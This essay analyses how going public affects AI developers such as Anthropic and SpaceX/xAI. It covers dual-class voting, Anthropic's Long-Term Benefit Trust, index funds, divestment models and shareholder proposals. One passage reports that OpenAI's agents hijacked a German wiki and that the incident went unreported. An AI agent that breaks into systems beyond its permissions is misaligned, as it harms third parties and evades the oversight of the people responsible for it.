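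Employees have more reason to worry because they get part of their pay in shares. While Anthropic was private, they could sell shares only when the company arranged a sale. Now they can check the price every day, and they can sell freely after the lock-up, a period following an IPO when insiders may not sell. Those who become rich by selling can also afford to resign over a safety dispute.

In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. To separate the effect of listing from other differences between the companies, he used swings in the Nasdaq after each filing, which affect whether an IPO goes ahead but should have little to do with the company's research. Companies that went public lost skilled inventors, and their own patents became less influential, although they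 also hired new inventors and bought technology from others. Most of these companies were far smaller than Anthropic. If the pattern holds for AI developers, those that go public could lose some of the employees who have put the most effective pressure on managers.

Listed companies also must publish results every quarter and can face lawsuits from shareholders they mislead. Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that someone might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of people. After newspapers exposed this in 2018 and the shares fell, shareholders sued, arguing that Facebook had presented a real event as a hypothetical one. An appeals court let that claim proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024.

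An AI developer could make the same mistake. OpenAI knew that its agents had hijacked a German wiki and did not report it. If a listed developer kept such an incident quiet while telling investors that its agents "could" break into other people's systems, a campaigner's exposure of it might also lead to a lawsuit. However, American securities law exists to protect investors' money, so a company has to disclose a safety incident only if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

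SpaceX has made such lawsuits much harder. It told buyers in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its bylaws would ban class actions, in which many shareholders sue together. Each shareholder would have to sue alone, normally in a Texas business court and without a jury. Someone who has lost $5,000 is unlikely to do that. Shareholders need to hold 3% of the company's shares to sue the directors on its behalf.

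SpaceX and Anthropic both sold many shares to small investors, some of whom are presumably also customers. SpaceX planned to reserve 30% of its IPO for them, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). Europeans alone could buy up to 55.6 million shares, worth $7.5 billion at the IPO price, under SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20%, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

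An angry customer who owns shares can cancel a subscription and sell the shares on the same day. SpaceX listed harm to its brand and its large number of small investors among the factors that could move its share price. But people who buy shares in a Musk company probably admire Musk more than the average customer does. Tesla's shares reached a record while the company was losing car buyers.

### More cash, and quarterly targets

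An IPO can also make a developer less dependent on investors by giving it a large cash reserve. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before its IPO at $131 billion, and the IPO and the private sale alongside it raised nearly $120 billion more. With about $250 billion and positive cash flow in the third quarter, Anthropic could ignore a low share price for years unless its growth slows and its computing commitments fall due. OpenAI has less than half as much cash and is losing money, so a loss of investor confidence would hurt it sooner.

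Quarterly reporting could discourage caution. If Anthropic delays a model for safety reasons, the lost sales will show up in its next results. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after a missed revenue target. A private developer would also lose money by pausing, but would not have to explain the loss publicly within three months.

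Research on pollution gives little reason to expect listing to make companies behave better. In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster compared the greenhouse gas emissions of American companies from 2007 to 2016, allowing for industry, location and other differences. Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute and to incur penalties from the environmental regulator. Private companies owned by investment firms polluted about as much as listed companies.

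OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all took money from investment firms while they were private, so they resemble the private companies in the study that polluted no less than listed ones. This suggests that an IPO would make little difference to their conduct. The study cannot prove this, because companies choose whether to list, and a power plant's emissions are much easier to measure than a developer's care over safety. Shive and Forster also found that listed companies polluted less when mutual funds owned more of their shares. Attentive shareholders may restrain companies, or mutual funds may prefer cleaner ones.

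### Who controls the votes

SpaceX has dual-class shares. Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. According to investingLive (2026), Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B before the IPO, which gave him 85.1% of the votes. He owned only about 42% of the equity, according to The Next Web. For example, if a founder owns 42 of a company's 100 shares, each with ten votes, and the other 58 shares have one vote each, the founder has 420 of 478 votes, or 88%. Musk had slightly less because some of his shares were Class A and other insiders also owned Class B. The new shares sold in the IPO reduced his share of the votes to 82.4%.

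Class B shareholders, voting as a separate group, also elect 51% of the board, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Officials who oversee public pension funds complained that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's founders have less power and a more complicated arrangement. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, two people familiar with the plan said that its purpose was to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic described five classes of shares in its prospectus:

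| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
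| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic told buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, Lichtenberg reports. The founders control 50.1% of the votes with about 9% of the equity (seven founders with 240 million shares each, out of the roughly 18 billion shares implied by a $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share). If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide. The founders lose their 50.1% when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the arrangement for 90 days.

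Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the founders' control. It has five seats, one of them vacant, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic says it designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and later three. The increase depended on time passing or on Anthropic raising certain amounts of money. Raising money could therefore shift power from investors to trustees with no shares, whereas at most startups it gives investors more power.

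The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders' share fills the other three. But the trust's power over one of its seats is limited, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes the holder without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and let employees decide. If the employees side with the founders, the trust's opponents can win a four-to-three majority. That seems to be why Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

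Campaigners may do better to target the trustees and employees than the shareholders. A trustee can respond to public concern without losing money, and employees could cast the deciding vote on a director. Mowshowitz is less hopeful about the trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees may also not share the critics' views, but if they did, Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against the public interest would help them.

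Investors have mostly accepted founder control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to data from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. The most promising companies can most easily demand founder control, so these figures don't show that it causes high returns. But investors who did well from such shares have little reason to insist on a vote.

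### Buyers who cannot refuse

An index fund holds the shares on a list, such as the Nasdaq 100, so that savers can own all of them cheaply. When a company joins the list, the fund has to buy its shares, whatever the fund's manager thinks of the company's conduct.

SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100 within days of its IPO, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX IPO Is Funded by Other People’s Pensions* (Hoffer, 2026). The S&P 500, another index that many funds copy, requires a company to have been listed for a year and to be profitable. Hoffer estimates that index funds bought about $20 billion of SpaceX shares, roughly a quarter of what the company sold. They will have to buy more as insiders sell, because an index usually counts only shares the public can trade. Hoffer estimates that if those shares rise from 3% or 4% of the company to half, index funds will need to buy about another $200 billion.

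Contrary to another of Hoffer's arguments, a rising share price does not force index funds to buy more, because the shares they already own rise in value too. For the same reason, a falling price does not force them to sell. Suppose a fund has $100 billion, of which 1%, or $1 billion, is in SpaceX. If a scandal halves SpaceX's share price, its weight in the index and the value of the fund's holding both fall by about half, so the fund neither sells nor buys.

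Index funds therefore protect a developer less than they seem to. They will not sell over a scandal, and they cannot refuse to buy shares that insiders sell. But the share price depends on the investors who do trade, and if those investors sell after a scandal, index funds will not buy more to support the price.

Campaigners could try to change the index's rules instead. After the social media company Snap sold non-voting shares in 2017, the company behind the S&P 500 stopped admitting new companies with several share classes, a policy it reversed in 2023. Index providers evidently listen to large investors who complain about voting rights, although they might be less willing to judge whether an AI developer is safe.

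### Investors who stayed away

Several investors publicly objected to SpaceX's IPO. In May 2026 AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund with about $25 billion, excluded the company from its investments. It called SpaceX's governance structure "catastrophic" and its price "grossly overvalued" (Grice 2026, *‘Novel and extreme’*). Public pension funds in New York and California also objected to the governance structure. Pension funds worried that the board was too close to Musk to challenge him, and that SpaceX did business with his other companies.

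SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, told potential buyers that SpaceX was overpriced and not transparent enough (Barbarino, 2026, *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*). It also objected to Musk's voting power, forced arbitration and the limits on shareholder proposals (Board Stewardship, *Activist Shareholder Group Raises Governance Concerns Over SpaceX*). SOC asked the stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to examine SpaceX's accounts, warning that the IPO would expose many investors to the company "unwillingly" (Accounting Today, *SpaceX financials flagged as concern to SEC*). The American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, made a similar request.

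None of these objections was mainly about how xAI treats the public. They would apply to a rocket company with no AI, and a lower price or a fairer voting structure might have resolved them. SOC did bring up xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, but its complaint was that SpaceX had failed to disclose information about xAI.

A group of AI safety nonprofits and two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, objected to xAI's conduct in an open letter to potential SpaceX investors. They argued that xAI's poor safety record created "unpriced risks", according to Encode. AI Directory reports that they cited past incidents involving Grok and asked SpaceX to share more information about xAI. Hedley thought that xAI took less care over safety than other major developers did. After the IPO, the finance professor Johan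 Sulaeman criticised xAI in *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision* (Sulaeman, 2026) for using fossil fuels to speed up AI training, and noted that shareholders could do very little about it.

| Critic | What they did about SpaceX | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| AkademikerPension | Refused to invest | Governance and price |
| New York and California pension funds | Complained before the IPO | Governance |
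| SOC Investment Group | Warned investors and wrote to the SEC | Governance, price and disclosure |
| American Federation of Teachers | Wrote to the SEC | Governance, price and accounting |
| Former OpenAI employees and nonprofits | Published an open letter to investors | xAI's safety record |

AkademikerPension is the only critic in the table known to have refused to buy, and its refusal made no visible difference. If it would otherwise have put 2% of its money into SpaceX, it withheld $500 million, or 0.6% of what the company raised. Hoffer reports that the IPO was three times oversubscribed, so SpaceX could have lost most of its orders and still sold every share. Investors often exaggerate their orders when they expect to receive only part of them, but demand clearly exceeded the number of shares on offer.

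SOC Investment Group also tried to stop or delay Anthropic's IPO. It says it asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks running the sale, to postpone the listing, and that it published a letter on 10 November urging investors to be cautious. Anthropic's shares began trading nine days later.

### Does refusing to buy work?

The campaign against apartheid is the largest test of divestment so far. The event study by Teoh and colleagues found little effect on companies with South African operations or on South Africa's own financial markets. It also found weak evidence that large institutions bought more shares in companies after those companies left the country. Some institutions may therefore have cared about a company's conduct, but other buyers were willing to own the shares those institutions avoided.

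Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen explain why in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). When some investors refuse to own a company, others have to hold more of it, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. This raises the company's cost of capital, meaning the return it has to offer investors. In a standard model of this kind, the increase is roughly

extra return = 5% × s ÷ (1 − s) × f × v × (1 − k²)

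Here 5% is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, s is the fraction of all investors' money held by those who refuse to buy the company's shares, and f is the company's fraction of the whole market. The variance v measures how much riskier the company's shares are than the market, and k is their correlation with other shares. If k is close to 1, investors can easily replace the company's shares with others, and divestment has little effect.

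Suppose a developer makes up 2.5% of the market, its shares swing three times as much as the market (so v is 9), and k is 0.5. If investors holding a tenth of all invested money refuse to buy the shares, the extra return is about 0.09 percentage points a year. A payoff ten years away would then be worth about 0.9% less today. That is twice the average fall after a boycott, but a refusal on that scale would be very hard to organise. If the developer is worth $2 trillion, the whole market is worth $80 trillion, so campaigners would need to recruit investors holding $8 trillion, equal to 320 funds the size of AkademikerPension.

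Berk and van Binsbergen's own estimate of how much existing ethical investment changes the cost of capital was even smaller, at less than a hundredth of a percentage point. They calculated that ethical investors would need to own more than 80% of all wealth to raise it by a full point. They also found no detectable effect on share prices when companies joined or left an ethical index, the FTSE USA 4Good. The test might miss a small effect, and the model does not account for the possibility that a famous fund's exit influences customers or lawmakers.

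An older study suggests that widespread avoidance can cost companies much more. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that American alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares returned about 3 percentage points a year more than comparable shares. Pension funds and similar institutions owned less of them, which could explain why they were cheap. But David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi argued in 2017 that the extra return disappears after allowing for how profitable these companies were and how little they invested. These industries also faced decades of lawsuits and regulation, so their shares might have been cheap even if pension funds had been willing to buy them.

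Money that an investor moves from one developer to another may flow back to the first. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). An investor who sells SpaceX over Grok's conduct and buys Anthropic instead still owns a company that pays SpaceX $15 billion a year.

### Does voting work?

Broccardo and colleagues concluded that shareholders who care about other people do more good by voting than by selling. Their result depends on binding majority votes, but at SpaceX one person holds most of the votes. Anthropic's seven founders, unusually, can give away their shares and keep their votes.

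In the earlier example from this model, a change costs the company $8 billion, and a shareholder votes for it if their own loss is below $12 million. A founder with 240 million of Anthropic's 18 billion shares would lose about $107 million and vote against the change. After giving away 80% of the shares, the founder would lose $21 million and still vote against it. After giving away 98%, which Lichtenberg says the arrangement allows, the founder would lose $2 million and vote for it. This assumes that founders stop caring about shares they have donated, but they may still care if a charity they support depends on the price.

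Under federal rules, a shareholder who has owned $25,000 of a company's shares for a year, or $2,000 for three years, can usually put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the company can ignore them even if they pass. In proposals on AI, shareholders usually ask for a report, which is a much smaller demand than an outside audit or a halt in training.

These proposals have won substantial support but no majority at Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta. In December 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a conservative group's proposal for a report on the risks of training AI on improperly obtained data. Earlier that year, proposals for reports on AI and misinformation won about 17% at Meta and 18% at Alphabet. Support was lower at these two companies partly because their founders hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% at Meta, and Alphabet's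 founders have about 51%. If they voted against the proposals, about 43% of the other votes at Meta (17 ÷ 39, before rounding) and about 36% at Alphabet were in favor.

Many shareholders in these companies evidently want to know more about AI risks, which counts against the idea that investors do not care. But they give up almost nothing by voting for a report. The large vote at Microsoft also concerned an issue that could lead to expensive copyright claims, so it may reflect worry about lawsuits more than about public opinion.

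In 2025 shareholders again rejected AI-related proposals at the four largest listed technology companies that build or sell advanced AI. The subjects included Meta's training data, the effect of data centres on Amazon's climate commitments, Alphabet's AI-targeted advertising, and customers' abuse of Microsoft's technology. For the 2026 annual-meeting season, the SEC stopped giving its opinion on most disputes over whether a company could leave a proposal off the ballot, so companies no longer had to persuade its staff first, although shareholders could still sue.

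Shareholders in the newly listed developers will find it even harder to bring proposals to a vote. People who bought Anthropic shares in the IPO cannot meet the one-year holding rule until November 2027, so their first proposals will probably reach a vote in 2028. SpaceX requires anyone submitting a proposal to have held 3% of the voting shares for six months. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX sought, a 3% stake is worth about $52 billion, which is three-fifths of the value of the shares it sold in its IPO and more than AkademikerPension's total assets.

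Anyone who meets SpaceX's threshold must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so no proposal can reach a vote unless its supporters have asked Musk to back it.

Shareholders can win concessions without a vote. In 2022 JPMorgan Chase agreed to an outside audit of its $30 billion commitment to racial equity after SOC took up the issue, according to Accounting Today. AI campaigners want similar outside audits, but JPMorgan had no controlling founder, and the audit did not threaten to delay its main product. Microsoft and Amazon are closer to JPMorgan's position than SpaceX or Anthropic are, because no shareholder has a majority of the votes at either company.
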